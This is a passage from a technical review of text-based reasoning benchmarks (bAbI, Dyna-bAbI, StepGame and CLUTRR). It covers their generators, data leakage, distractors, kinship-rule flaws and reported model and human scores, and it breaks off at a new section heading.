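Shi and colleagues also cite Palm, Paquet and Winther, the developers of the Recurrent Relational Network, who argued in 2018 that a single relational step is enough for all of bAbI. In a relational step, a network compares the items in a story with each other. Further steps let it combine the results of earlier comparisons, which longer chains of reasoning require.

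The argument is easy to follow for path finding. In the story of the museum and the bakery, the two sentences that mention the station contain the whole route, and a network that compares all pairs at once will compare those two in its first round. Shi and colleagues report scores that fit this. The Relation Network, a shallow design that compares things two at a time, scored 98.6% on path finding, about twice the score of the Recurrent Relational Network, which uses repeated rounds. Task 3 fits less neatly, because no pair of sentences contains its answer. But if Palm and colleagues are right, even a perfect bAbI score is little evidence of whether a system can keep going from one inference to the next.

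Scores also depend on the names in the stories. Test stories use the same people and places as the training stories. Shi and colleagues report that in 2020 experiments by Chen, Fu and colleagues, accuracy dropped dramatically when test stories used unseen names or contained more names.

Such a drop is unsurprising given the design of an End-to-End Memory Network, which stores a separate set of numbers for each word and adjusts them only when the word appears in training. To answer the milk question, the network has to match "Priya" in the content vector of sentence 3 with "Priya" in the matching vector of sentence 4. Training aligns these two representations of the name. If a test story has exactly the same structure but is about Wanda, whose name never appeared in training, the numbers for "Wanda" are still at their random starting values, so the second pass can't make the match and the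 network can't answer the question.

This is partly an engineering problem, since a network already trained on ordinary text containing thousands of names does not start with a random representation of "Wanda". But it also shows that what the bAbI networks learned was tied to particular words, whereas the rule that a carried object goes where its carrier goes should hold for any carrier.

### Recombining the ingredients

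Pre-trained language models do not have the problem with names, at least not in this form, but T5's drop to 67.4% on recombined items shows that they have trouble with new combinations. Tamari and colleagues made those items with Dyna-bAbI, a program that treats a task as a combination of events (such as moving or handing something over), language features (such as pronouns or "either … or"), and question types. The released tasks use only a few of the possible combinations. For instance, pronouns occur in stories where people walk around but never in stories where they carry things.

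They trained each system on released tasks and tested it on new stories in which all the ingredients of those tasks could occur together. They did this for two tasks (two supporting facts and basic coreference), for seven tasks and for twelve. On the original test items EntNet, STM and the language model T5 scored between 96% and 99.9% in all three settings. On the recombined items they scored as follows:

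| System | Two tasks | Seven tasks | Twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntNet | 72.0% | 22.2% | 32.0% |
| STM | 67.6% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| T5 | 98.1% | 62.7% | 67.4% |

The networks designed for bAbI did much worse than T5, which was pre-trained on general text. BiDAF, a general question-answering network without such pre-training, scored 30.5% with seven tasks, not far above STM. Tamari and colleagues conclude that pre-training matters much more here than a special architecture for relational reasoning, and they doubt that such architectures work as intended.

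The recombined items are also harder because many need more supporting facts. With seven tasks, about six in ten items need three, and T5's accuracy fell from 87% on one-fact questions to 72% on two-fact and 54% on three-fact questions. Longer chains explain part of the drop, but the 13-point loss on one-fact questions must have another cause, such as unfamiliar context around the fact.

Questions about handovers show how specific the gaps are. If Tom hands Priya the milk and Priya is in the office, then Tom is in the office too. Only two of the twelve tasks contain handovers, and they ask who gave what to whom or how many objects someone holds, so a system can solve them without learning that giver and receiver are in the same place. In the seven-task test, T5 correctly answered 12% of the two-fact questions that depended on a handover, and RoBERTa, another pre-trained model, answered 7%.

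Because the recombined items may test knowledge the training data never supplied, Tamari and colleagues tried adding it. They added to the stories in the twelve tasks every question they could ask about where a person or object was, which raised the number of training questions from 108,000 to about 369,000. T5's accuracy on the recombined items rose only from 67.4% to 72.2%. They then generated a much smaller set, under 25,000 questions, in which the number of supporting facts varied evenly but pronouns and similar features still occurred only with movement. Training on this set raised T5's accuracy to 84.8%, and to 95.8% in the seven-task version. More varied questions helped far more than a larger number of questions. This is a serious criticism of the released data, in which most questions need one or two facts regardless of the size of the training set.

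Even then, T5 failed on some combinations. For example, Priya is in either the office or the garden, and she drops the milk. Tom is in either the garden or the kitchen, and he picks the milk up. He must be where she is, so both are in the garden. T5's accuracy on yes/no questions of this type was close to zero, worse than guessing.

### Whether the fault lies with one release

A defender of bAbI can argue that all these faults are in one released dataset. Weston and colleagues also published the program that generates the data, so if the released files are leaky or too easy, anyone can generate new ones with other settings.

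The defence is a good one for leakage if the settings change. New items generated at the default settings come from the same 5,760 cores, so new training and test sets would overlap as much as the old ones. But *bAbI tasks* can generate longer routes. With three steps instead of two, the same count gives 360 choices of places, 36 routes and 8 phrasings, or about 104,000 cores, and 10,000 training items would cover roughly a tenth of them. The program can also lengthen the chain of comparisons in size reasoning, put more pronouns into stories about people moving around, and load places and people from a text file, so test items can use unseen names. However, the number of steps in a route plus the number of places off it cannot exceed five.

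The defence is weaker for recombination. Tamari and colleagues report that a hard-coded script generates each original task, with no convenient way to adjust a question's difficulty or choose which elements to combine. An option can change how often pronouns occur, but yes/no questions about handovers require new code. Tamari and colleagues therefore rewrote the simulator in Python and put such choices into a configuration file.

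A better generator also does not correct existing scores. Tamari and colleagues note that researchers in 2020 and 2021 were still reporting results on the original files for new architectures. Researchers who switch to new items can no longer compare their results directly with these, which probably helped to keep the old files in use.

Harder items also stay hard only for systems that have not trained on similar ones. Tamari and colleagues trained T5 further on recombined stories that were not in the test. After 500 examples per question type, its accuracy passed 90% on both the seven-task and the twelve-task versions. They take this as proof that the model could learn the material and that the old training data had been too poor. It also means that a fixed set of recombined stories would soon produce the same near-perfect scores as the original once people train on it.

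## StepGame: spatial relations chained over one to ten steps

Shi and colleagues built StepGame to replace bAbI's positional reasoning and path finding tasks, which they criticized for leakage and for having few names, only four directions and chains of at most two facts. StepGame has 26 names, eight directions, about 200 sentence patterns and chains of up to ten facts.

### How the generator builds an item

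Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the original descriptions for the templates. Each worker saw a picture of two objects and described where one lay relative to the other. Shi and colleagues removed the bad answers, showed the good ones to the next round of workers and told them not to repeat these, and stopped when no new patterns came in. They then adapted each direction's patterns to the other directions. This produced 23 templates each for left and right, 27 each for above and below, and 26 for each diagonal. One template for the upper right puts a letter at the "2 position of a clock face". A few templates state a different direction from the one intended, so some labels are wrong.

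The generator makes an item in three steps:

1. It draws k + 1 different letters, puts them in a row, and draws one of the eight directions for each of the k neighbouring pairs.
2. It picks two of the letters at random for the question.
3. It writes each of the k relations with a random template, shuffles the sentences and works out the answer from the chain.

StepGame draws each direction independently, so a chain can fold back on itself and put two letters on the same spot. The benchmark therefore has a ninth answer, "overlap".

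Take k = 3 and the letters H, P, D and W. The generator draws "above" for P relative to H, "upper right" for D relative to P, and "left" for W relative to D. The story might read:

1. D is to the upper right of P.
2. W is on the left side of D.
3. H is directly below P.

The question is where W is relative to H. Each direction is a step on a grid, and the answer is the sum of the steps:

(0, 1) + (1, 1) + (−1, 0) = (0, 2).

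The first coordinate is zero and the second is positive, so W is above H. To find this, a reader has to reverse the relation in sentence 3, because it places H relative to P, and then use the sentences in the order 3, 1, 2.

### Distractors

The generator can add all three kinds of noise to this story. The sentence "K is below B" would be disconnected noise, and "T is to the right of D" would be irrelevant noise. The pair "C is above P" and "D is to the right of C" would be supporting noise, because it connects P to D through C, and (0, 1) + (1, 0) gives the same displacement as sentence 1. Adding these four sentences lengthens the story from three sentences to seven, but the answer is still "above".

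The generator sets the kind and amount of noise at random, and it adds supporting noise only to chains of more than two letters. The dataset's description on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, gives an example with k = 1. One sentence places J to the upper right of B. The question is where B is relative to J, and the answer is "lower-left". The other two sentences, one about S and J and one about V and A, are distractors.

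The noisy stories contain roughly two distracting sentences at k = 1, six at k = 5 and seven at k = 10. These estimates rely on a later check of the templates. *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Hogg and Cohn, 2024) counted the test items that contain at least one faulty sentence. In the clean set at k = 1, where each story is one sentence long, the share is 7.64%. If every sentence is faulty with that probability, 54.8% of ten-sentence stories should contain a fault, which is close to the measured 54.3% for clean items at k = 10. The same calculation gives noisy stories of about 3 sentences at k = 1, 11 at k = 5 and 17 at k = 10, and subtracting the k sentences of the clean story leaves the distractors.

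### How many steps a question takes

Because the question can be about any two letters, it often takes fewer than k hops. A chain of k + 1 letters has k(k + 1)/2 pairs, of which k + 1 − d are d links apart, so the average distance is (k + 2)/3. At k = 10, a question takes four hops on average, and only one in 55 spans the whole chain. The Hugging Face description defines k as the maximum number of hops.

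This also means that even clean stories contain sentences the question does not need. At k = 5, the average question needs between two and three of the five sentences. The noise in the test set creates arrangements that clean stories never have, such as a letter with three neighbours, a closed loop or a separate group of letters.

### How many different items there are

Shi and colleagues give a formula for the number of possible items before templates and distractors:

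N(k) = (k + 1)! · C(26, k + 1) · 16ᵏ · k!/2 · 2 · C(k + 1, 2),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The first two factors count the ordered choices of letters. The 16 is eight directions times two ways of stating each one, as in "A is left of B" and "B is right of A". The sentences can come in k! orders, and the formula halves this because a chain read from its other end is the same chain. The last part counts the pairs of letters a question can be about, in either order.

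At k = 1 this gives 2 × 325 × 16 × ½ × 2 = 10,400 items. At k = 2 it gives 6 × 2,600 × 256 × 1 × 6 = 23,961,600, and at k = 3 about 53 billion.

The large numbers are meant to prevent leakage. Shi and colleagues compared the training and test items, again before templates and distractors were added, and found that 1.09% of the test items also occur in the training set. All of these have k = 1. The overlap is zero for larger k, compared with 80.2% for the cores of bAbI's path-finding items.

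The 1.09% is lower than the formula implies. The training set has 10,000 items with k = 1, and that many random draws from 10,400 possibilities would cover about 62% of them. A tenth of the 100,000 test items also have k = 1, so about 6% of the test set should repeat training items. Either the generator avoided most repeats, or Shi and colleagues used a stricter criterion for a match than the formula implies.

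The zero at k = 2 depends on counting the same puzzle with different letters as a different puzzle. There are 15,600 ways to assign three letters in order, and dividing by that number leaves only 1,536 distinct patterns at k = 2, nearly all of which would appear in a training set of 10,000 random items. At k = 3 there are 147,456 patterns, and 10,000 items would cover about 7% of them. So a two-link test item without distractors is almost always a training puzzle with new names, like the matches that Yang, Huang and colleagues found after renaming letters. A system still has to handle the new names, which bAbI's networks often could not do, but it does not need a general rule for adding up steps.

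### The 2022 experiment

Shi and colleagues trained each network on 10,000 clean items for each k from 1 to 5 and tested it on 10,000 noisy items for each k from 1 to 10. They ran every network five times and reported the mean.

The five baselines are the Relation Network, the Recurrent Relational Network, STM, the Universal Transformer and TPR-RNN. Shi and colleagues also tested all five on bAbI's two spatial tasks. The Universal Transformer passes the text repeatedly through one attention layer. TPR-RNN reads a story sentence by sentence and stores the facts as tensor products, which combine pairs of vectors into one array.

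TP-MANN, their own network, builds on the same idea. To store the fact that item f belongs to role r, it multiplies every number in the vector f by every number in the vector r, which gives a matrix f rᵀ. The sum of many such matrices is a memory M = Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ. Multiplying M by a role returns the item stored with it, exactly if the roles are perpendicular vectors of length one. TP-MANN's memory has three dimensions, so an entry can link one letter, a relation and another letter. The network first stores every sentence in both directions. Then, in each of several rounds, it looks up what the memory already holds for each sentence, writes new links based on what it finds, and subtracts old entries that conflict. In the example, such a link could connect H directly to D. Every round uses the same weights, so more rounds do not make the network larger.

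The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| Network | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network | 22.6 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 11.5 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Recurrent Relational Network | 24.1 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| Universal Transformer | 45.1 | 28.4 | 17.4 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| STM | 53.4 | 36.0 | 23.0 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| TPR-RNN | 70.3 | 46.0 | 36.1 | 24.8 | 22.3 | 12.7 |
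| TP-MANN | 85.8 | 60.3 | 50.2 | 31.3 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

All six networks had averaged at least 97% on bAbI's positional reasoning, so StepGame is clearly harder for them. Four of the five baselines end within one percentage point of the 11.1% chance level. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy as k increases to the additional inference steps, but the table only partly supports this.

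Questions with k = 1 need no chaining. A network has to find the one sentence that mentions both letters and, about half the time, reverse the relation it states. The Relation Network answered 22.6% of these questions correctly and the Recurrent Relational Network 24.1%. Because both usually failed even without chaining, their scores on longer chains are little evidence about chaining.

TP-MANN's accuracy drops 25 points between k = 1 and k = 2, both of which occur in training, but fewer than 3 points between k = 5 and k = 6, the first length not seen in training. If unseen chain lengths were the main difficulty, the larger drop should come at k = 6.

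More likely, the test mixes two difficulties, distractors and length. The networks never saw a distractor in training. By the estimate above, a noisy test story at k = 3 is as long as the longest training story, and one at k = 5 is about twice as long. Even the "familiar" half of the table therefore includes stories longer than any in training. The share of items with at least one faulty sentence also rises with k, which can lower the score of a network that reads correctly.

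A network that makes mistakes on StepGame's noisy test may still have learned to add up steps along a chain, and may fail only because it never had to handle a loop or a stray pair of letters in training. Shi and colleagues justify the noisy test by assuming that any network that makes mistakes on it has not learned to infer spatial relations, which is too strong. The paper's main results show only the noisy scores, which measure chaining and robustness together. The scores on clean test sets, which separate the two, are in an appendix.

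Shi and colleagues also varied the number of rounds in TP-MANN from one to six. More rounds helped, especially on longer chains, but the network needed fewer rounds than k. They suggest that it may combine several links in parallel. A simpler explanation is that each question asks about two letters chosen at random, so the average question at k = 5 spans only 2.3 links.

### What a constant answer would score

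StepGame's majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer, can exceed the 11.1% chance level. The Hugging Face description doesn't give label counts, but the sampling procedure determines the expected label distribution. The calculation below is not from Shi and colleagues.

If the question is about the two ends of a two-hop chain, the labels are nearly even. There are 8 × 8 = 64 equally likely pairs of directions. In 8 of them the second step undoes the first, so "overlap" has a share of 12.5%. The answer is "above" in 7 pairs. In one, both steps go up, and in the other six, one step goes right, the other goes left, and the net vertical movement is upward. By symmetry the other three straight directions also get 7 pairs each, and so do the four diagonals, which gives each of the eight directions a share of 10.9%.

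With more hops, diagonal answers become more common than straight ones, because a straight answer requires the movement along one axis to cancel exactly. Each step goes left with probability 3/8, right with probability 3/8, and neither way with probability 1/4. After ten steps, the horizontal movement cancels 14.3% of the time, and both axes cancel 2.0% of the time. "Above" and the other three straight answers each get half the difference, 6.1%, and the four diagonals together get 73.5%.

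| Hops | Overlap | Each straight direction | Each diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.0% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 7.8% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 6.1% | 18.4% |

A program that always answered "upper-right" would score about 18% on questions spanning ten links. If the generator picks the two letters at random, as Shi and colleagues describe, some questions span fewer than k links, which would lower the program's score to 14.6% at k = 10. At k = 5 it would score 13.1%.

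TP-MANN's 21.5% at k = 10 is nearly double the chance level, but only 3 to 7 points above the score from always giving the same answer, depending on which figure is used. All five baselines score below the constant answer, so they did not learn even the best single guess.

The available label counts are too few to test the calculation properly. The most frequent label made up 19% of the 200 items that Yang, Huang and colleagues used. This is compatible with either way of choosing the letters, because the largest of several similar shares in a small sample tends to exceed its true value. Counting the labels in the full test files, separately for each k, would settle the question.

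### What the grid leaves out

StepGame's letters are points and every step has the same length, so each story has exactly one layout and each question exactly one answer. This leaves out the ambiguity of real descriptions. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) point out in *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* that "A is east of B" ordinarily means only that A lies further east, by any distance.

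In the story of H, P, D and W, the answer "above" is correct only if W is exactly as far to the left of D as D is to the right of P. If W is further left, it lies to the upper left of H, and if it is closer to D, it lies to the upper right. The sentences therefore allow three answers, even if "left" means exactly horizontal and "above" means exactly vertical.

Most long chains are like this. Without fixed step lengths, the horizontal part of an answer is certain only if the route never goes both left and right, and the vertical part only if it never goes both up and down. A route of d steps that meets both conditions uses only the three directions of one quadrant, such as up, right and upper right. Of the 8ᵈ possible routes, 4 · 3ᵈ − 4 meet both conditions, after subtracting the four straight routes, which would otherwise be counted twice. These routes make up 100% of the total for one step,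 50% for two, 20% for three, 3% for five, and about one in 4,500 for ten. Almost every question about letters many steps apart therefore has a single answer only because of the grid.

This matters less for a network trained on StepGame, which can learn the convention from thousands of labelled examples. A language model without such training has to get it from the prompt. If the prompt omits it, the best answer is often "cannot be determined", which is not one of StepGame's labels.

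Li and colleagues built a different test, RoomSpace, from simulated three-dimensional rooms with furniture. It describes a room either from above, with compass directions, or from the southern door looking in, with words like "in front of". Some versions also say whether two objects are close or far apart. A story may fit several layouts, so a program accepts a proposed relation if it finds at least one complete layout that satisfies both the relation and all the sentences. It searches by placing the objects one at a time on a grid and going back when a placement breaks a constraint.

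RoomSpace still depends partly on a grid. When distances were added, many more stories had no solution on a 9 × 9 grid than on a 12 × 12 grid, although every story describes a room that exists in the simulation. RoomSpace also still treats objects as points, since the program compares only their centres, and Li and colleagues leave size and shape to future work.

The grid is also useful because it reduces the spatial part of StepGame to adding small numbers, so errors should mostly come from elsewhere. Li and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is finding the chain among shuffled sentences, because GPT-4 did well at the remaining steps when it received the links in order. If they are right, StepGame tests the ability to search a list of linked facts more than spatial reasoning.

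StepGame's first author lists further limits in a doctoral thesis, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025). The nine answers leave out distance, containment, three-dimensional orientation and motion. The templates rarely use pronouns or leave out words, so high accuracy need not carry over to ordinary prose. Because the objects are single letters, the benchmark cannot test how spatial language interacts with knowledge of the world. A reader who learns that the lamp is above the desk and the rug below it can catch a misreading by knowing what rooms usually look like, which is not possible when the objects are called H and P.

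## CLUTRR: family relations inferred from short stories

The characters in CLUTRR (Compositional Language Understanding and Text-based Relational Reasoning) are members of a family, rather than letters as in StepGame. A program assembles the stories from text that people wrote. Each story states several family relations, and the system has to infer another.

Sinha and colleagues give each question only as an ordered pair of names, because Kaushik and Lipton had shown that the wording of a question can reveal the answer. The system chooses one of 22 kinship terms, so random guessing scores about 4.5%.

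### From a family tree to a story

The generator builds an item in four steps:

1. It creates a random family of men and women, marries some of them and gives them children. It then applies a list of kinship rules again and again to fill in the remaining relations, such as grandparents and uncles.
2. It picks one relation at random as the target, which the story must imply but not state.
3. It works backwards from the target to k facts that imply it. At each step it picks one fact and replaces it with two facts that together imply it under one of the rules. This is backward chaining, which runs from a conclusion to its premises. Each replacement adds one fact, so k facts take k − 1 replacements.
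4. It turns the k facts into a story.

Crowdworkers wrote the text used in step 4. Sinha and colleagues showed each worker up to three facts and the relation they imply, and asked for a short story that mentions every fact but not the implied relation. Other workers reviewed the stories, and the benchmark uses the 79% that passed.

The 6,016 paraphrases contain 3,797 different words, and two paraphrases of the same facts share only a fifth of their words on average. There are fewer paraphrases for each combination as the number of facts grows. There are 20 possible single facts, 58 combinations of two facts and 236 of three. A single fact has about 93 paraphrases on average, while a combination of three has fewer than ten.

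To make longer stories, the generator replaces the names in several paraphrases with placeholders and joins the paraphrases together. Every story with four or more facts therefore contains at least two pieces that workers wrote separately, and the pieces don't always fit together. In one published sample, Kenneth is male in the generator's record, but the story mentions "Kenneth and her mom".

### A three-fact example

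The notation r(X, Y) means "Y is X's r". The rules use gender-neutral relations such as child and sibling, and the generator chooses between "niece" and "nephew" at the end, based on Y's gender.

Suppose the target is niece-or-nephew(Hugo, Dana). The generator looks for a rule that produces this relation and finds

niece-or-nephew(X, Y) ← sibling(X, Z) and child(Z, Y).

It replaces the target with sibling(Hugo, Anna) and child(Anna, Dana). Next it picks the second of these facts and applies the rule

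child(X, Y) ← child(X, Z) and sibling(Z, Y),

which gives child(Anna, Leo) and sibling(Leo, Dana). The three facts might become this story:

1. Hugo drove his sister Anna to the airport.
2. Anna had packed a present for her son Leo.
3. Dana begged her brother Leo to open it.

The question is what Dana is to Hugo. A reader applies the rules in the opposite order. Leo is Anna's child and Dana is Leo's sibling, so Dana is Anna's child. Anna is Hugo's sibling, so Dana is Hugo's niece or nephew. The order matters because a reader who starts with the first two sentences learns that Leo is Hugo's nephew and then needs a rule about a nephew's sibling, which is not among the 16 that Sinha and colleagues list.

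Choosing between "niece" and "nephew" requires Dana's gender, which is not part of the chain. In sentence 3, "brother" describes Leo, and only "her" shows that Dana is female. With "his" instead, the three facts would be the same but the answer would be "nephew". When Yang and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate CLUTRR stories into logical facts, they wrote separate prompts to extract the relations and the genders.

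In the 2019 experiments, Sinha and colleagues replaced each name with a placeholder token so that no network could associate an answer with a particular name. This also removed the clues to gender that names often give, so some items cannot be answered with certainty. In one of their two-fact samples, Charles has a son called Christopher, and Christopher is Randolph's nephew. The question is what Randolph is to Charles, and the label is "brother". Without the names, nothing in the story shows whether Randolph is a man, so a network can only guess between "brother" and "sister".

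### Where the rules depart from real families

Another problem with the story of Charles and Randolph is that Randolph could be the brother of Charles's wife, and so Charles's brother-in-law. The generator's rules exclude this possibility because they treat any uncle of a person's child as that person's brother. A similar rule treats any grandparent of a person's child as that person's parent, although a child normally has grandparents on both sides.

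Sinha and colleagues describe the rules as logically sound and chosen to avoid ambiguity, though they acknowledge in a footnote that they oversimplified kinship. In one of their five-fact samples, the rules conflict with the story. Kristin is Brad's mother, and Brad's sister Diane has a father, Elmer. Elmer's brother Steven has a son, Bradford. The question is how Bradford is related to Kristin, and the label "nephew" fits everyday usage. But the published rules produce that label only by treating Steven as Kristin's own brother, when he is the brother of her children's father. If the question were how Steven is related to Kristin, the same rules would give "brother".

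"Brother-in-law" and "sister-in-law" are among the 22 possible answers, but none of the published rules produces them. A system that answers "brother-in-law" in Randolph's case is therefore marked wrong, even though the answer is a reasonable reading.

Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, also point to step-relatives and half-siblings as cases where the benchmark's rules give one answer but real kinship allows more than one. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, found nine short test stories in which the rules give two different relations for the same pair of people. A network trained on CLUTRR can learn these conventions from the labels, but a language model without that training follows ordinary usage and can lose points for it. An early release, CLUTRR 1.0, also has outright labeling errors, which researchers later found with a logic solver.

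### What "inductive" means here

Sinha and colleagues call CLUTRR a benchmark for inductive reasoning, which works out rules from examples, whereas deduction applies rules the reasoner already has. They took the idea from inductive logic programming, a branch of AI in which a program searches for general rules that explain the facts and examples it is given. Family relations are a classic exercise in that field. Sinha writes in the blog post *Introducing CLUTRR* that this older work differs because its programs received some of the rules as background knowledge.

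No CLUTRR story states that a sibling's daughter is a niece. A network that starts with no knowledge of language has to learn this from thousands of stories labelled "niece", while also learning what "sister" means and how sentences express it. Each story has new people, so the network cannot memorise facts about particular families.

A language model has already learned what an uncle is from its general training text, so CLUTRR mostly tests whether it can make deductions with rules it has learned. It can still make errors by recalling a rule wrongly or misapplying it. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) attributed 65% of language models' mistakes on CLUTRR with chain-of-thought prompts to incorrect rules.

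Zhu and colleagues then brought back the need to infer rules from examples. They had the model write down every rule it used on a set of training examples, kept the rules that appeared often enough and usually led to correct answers, and added these to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's average accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on a version of CLUTRR that lists the relations without a story.

Familiar words also help language models when the prompt defines every relation. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) tested models on 500 kinship problems, each written once in ordinary English and once with invented words. For example, the prompt might define "wug" as "sibling". Four language models that had to answer without visible reasoning scored between 5 and 36 points higher on the ordinary version. When Pashby allowed up to 512 tokens of reasoning, the difference shrank to less than two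 points for all four.

Pashby's prompts define the invented words, so they test whether a model can use unfamiliar terms. To test induction, a researcher would have to leave out the definitions and let the model infer the meaning of "wug" from labelled examples.

### Three things kept out of training

Sinha and colleagues keep three kinds of material for the test:

- **New wording.** They reserve 20% of the paraphrases for test stories. A network that has only memorised sentences will fail on these, so this hold-out tests reading.
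- **New combinations.** They reserve 10% of the possible combinations of three or more facts. This tests systematic generalisation, since a network might meet the whole chain from Hugo to Dana, for example, only in the test. All two-fact combinations stay in training, since they are the rules from which a network has to build everything else.
- **Longer chains.** They train on stories with two and three facts, or with two, three and four, and test on up to ten. This tests length generalisation.

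The 2018 prototype shows why testing on new stories is not enough. Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*, generated all their sentences from simple templates. A family with three generations and three children per couple allows only 40 different three-fact chains, counting gender. With 4,000 training stories of this length, each chain would appear about 100 times. An LSTM trained on these stories scored 100% on new three-fact stories, 46.6% on four-fact stories and 0% on stories with five or six facts. It could have earned the perfect score by memorising the 40 chains.

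The hold-outs are optional in the public code. According to the README, training and test data share the same combinations and paraphrases by default, a setup the developers label "EASY as data leak". Two separate options turn on the hold-outs for wording and for combinations. Anyone reading a score on newly generated CLUTRR data therefore needs to know which options the researchers used.

### The 2019 experiments

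Sinha and colleagues trained each system on 5,000 stories for every value of k and tested it on 100 stories per value. They ran every experiment ten times with newly generated stories and reported the average.

Six of the seven systems read the stories as text. Two were LSTMs, which differed in how they summarised the story, and a third was the Relation Network. MAC goes over the story several times and can look for different information each time. BERT is a language model already trained on general text. Sinha and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. BERT-LSTM adds a trainable LSTM to the fixed BERT. The seventh system, a graph attention network (GAT), received each family as a ready-made graph.

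On clean stories with two or three facts, the graph attention network (GAT) scored 100%. The best text system, BERT-LSTM, scored 67%, and plain BERT scored only 37%. Every system became less accurate as the chains grew longer. Adding four-fact stories to the training set helped all of them, GAT the most. In *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories*, Li and Minervini (2022) retested a GAT trained on two to four facts, and it scored 46% on ten-fact chains.

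Part of GAT's decline may come from its design. In each round of processing, a person's representation takes in information from that person's direct relatives, and Sinha and colleagues used three rounds. In a ten-fact chain, the representations of the two people in the question can therefore cover at most three facts each, which leaves out the four in the middle. The network also uses an average over the whole family, but averaging doesn't preserve the order of those four facts. Longer chains are also harder for language models. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) report 89% for GPT-5.4 on two or three facts and 60% on eight to ten.

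To find out whether the text systems' errors came from reading or reasoning, Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with only a fifth of the paraphrases and used the same ones in training and test. The combinations of facts in the test were still new. All the text systems now performed almost as well as GAT.

Sinha and colleagues interpret this result in two ways. They conclude in the main text that the systems can combine facts but fail because of unfamiliar wording. In the appendix, they write that systems exploit the language to reach the answer, which is a reason to keep the paraphrases separate. Both interpretations are possible. A paraphrase of three facts always implies the same relation between the people at its ends, apart from gender, so a network that has memorised the paraphrase can treat the three facts as one. A long story would then need fewer steps than its value of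 k suggests.

Another experiment supports the first interpretation. Sinha and colleagues replaced the paraphrases with simple sentences like those in bAbI and trained the systems on stories with distractors. Over twelve combinations of training and test conditions, the LSTM with attention averaged 83%, compared with 47% on the paraphrased stories. GAT, which does not take the text as input, averaged 82% in both cases. The stories had only two or three facts, so the experiment shows that wording caused most of the gap on short chains, but it did not test long ones.

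### Distractors that raised scores

Distractors should make a story harder, or at least no easier. Sinha and colleagues trained every system on clean stories with two and three facts, then tested it on stories of the same lengths with each kind of noise. The average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| System | Clean | Supporting noise | Irrelevant noise | Disconnected noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
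| LSTM with attention | 58 | 76 | 70 | 49 |
| LSTM with averaging | 53 | 64 | 76 | 45 |
| Relation Network | 49 | 58 | 59 | 50 |
| MAC | 63 | 71 | 69 | 59 |
| BERT | 37 | 28 | 24 | 24 |
| BERT-LSTM | 67 | 66 | 55 | 50 |
| GAT | 100 | 24 | 51 | 80 |

The four text systems without BERT all scored higher with supporting or irrelevant noise than without it, and most of these gains are probably real. Sinha and colleagues describe the margins in their results as standard errors over ten runs, but one margin is 22 points. A standard error that large would require a standard deviation of about 70 points, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 100. The margins are probably standard deviations, which would make the standard errors about a third of the reported margins. The LSTM with attention's 18-point gain from supporting noise would then have a standard error of about 2.

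Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences contain cues, for example about gender. In the story of Charles and Randolph, a distractor might mention Randolph and "his" dog-loving sister. The chain doesn't need that sentence, but a network that would otherwise have to guess between "brother" and "sister" could tell from "his" which word is right.

This explanation fits the differences between the kinds of noise. Supporting and irrelevant facts can involve the people in the question, so they can reveal those people's gender. Disconnected facts are about strangers and did not help. Supporting facts also provide another route between the two people, which might help a network that misread the first. But irrelevant facts provide no second route, and they still raised the score of the LSTM with averaging from 53% to 76%.

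The results of training with noise support the same conclusion. After training on stories with supporting facts, the LSTM with attention scored 67% on new stories of that kind but only 38% on clean ones. Removing unnecessary sentences should not hurt a system that relies on the chain. With the simple bAbI-style sentences, the same LSTM scored 96% on both kinds of story, so the dependence on extra facts seems to come from the crowdworkers' prose.

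None of this proves that gender is the cue. One could test this directly by counting "niece" as correct when the label is "nephew", and likewise for the other gendered pairs. If the gains from noise disappeared under this scoring, gender would explain them.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that BERT did not benefit because it already captures the gender of the characters. This is doubtful, because the experiment replaced the names with numbers or placeholders, and BERT cannot infer a person's gender from a number. BERT may be better at using pronouns, but it scored 37% on clean stories, so it still had room to improve.

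GAT receives the facts directly, so it doesn't rely on cues in the wording, but supporting noise still reduced its accuracy from 100% to 24%. It had trained only on simple chains, and supporting facts turn part of the chain into a loop. After training on stories with loops, it scored 98% on new ones but only 50% on irrelevant noise, where an extra branch leads away from the chain. Sinha and colleagues write that disconnected facts did not affect GAT, but its average accuracy fell to 80% when they were added, with large differences between runs.

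GAT's results are a further reason not to read low scores on StepGame's noisy test as an inability to follow a chain.

### How people scored

Sinha and colleagues also gave clean stories to two groups of people. Crowdworkers had up to 30 minutes per puzzle but took an average of 1 minute 23 seconds. Trained annotators had no time limit, could use pen and paper, and took about six minutes.

| Facts in the story | Crowdworkers | Trained annotators |
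|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 77.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 47.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 100% |
| 6 | 40.6% | 100% |

The crowdworkers probably scored low more because they were careless than because they lacked ability, since they used only a small part of the time available. The drop between three and four facts is by far the largest, and four facts is the length at which every story has to be assembled from separate paraphrases. The extra fact and the less coherent story may both have contributed.

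The trained annotators' perfect scores show that people can solve the puzzles and follow the benchmark's conventions, at least on the stories they saw. Sinha and colleagues do not report how many stories they used, and they left testing people on stories with distractors for future work, so there is no human score to compare with the systems' results on those stories.

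## CLUTRR answered from the family graph instead of the text

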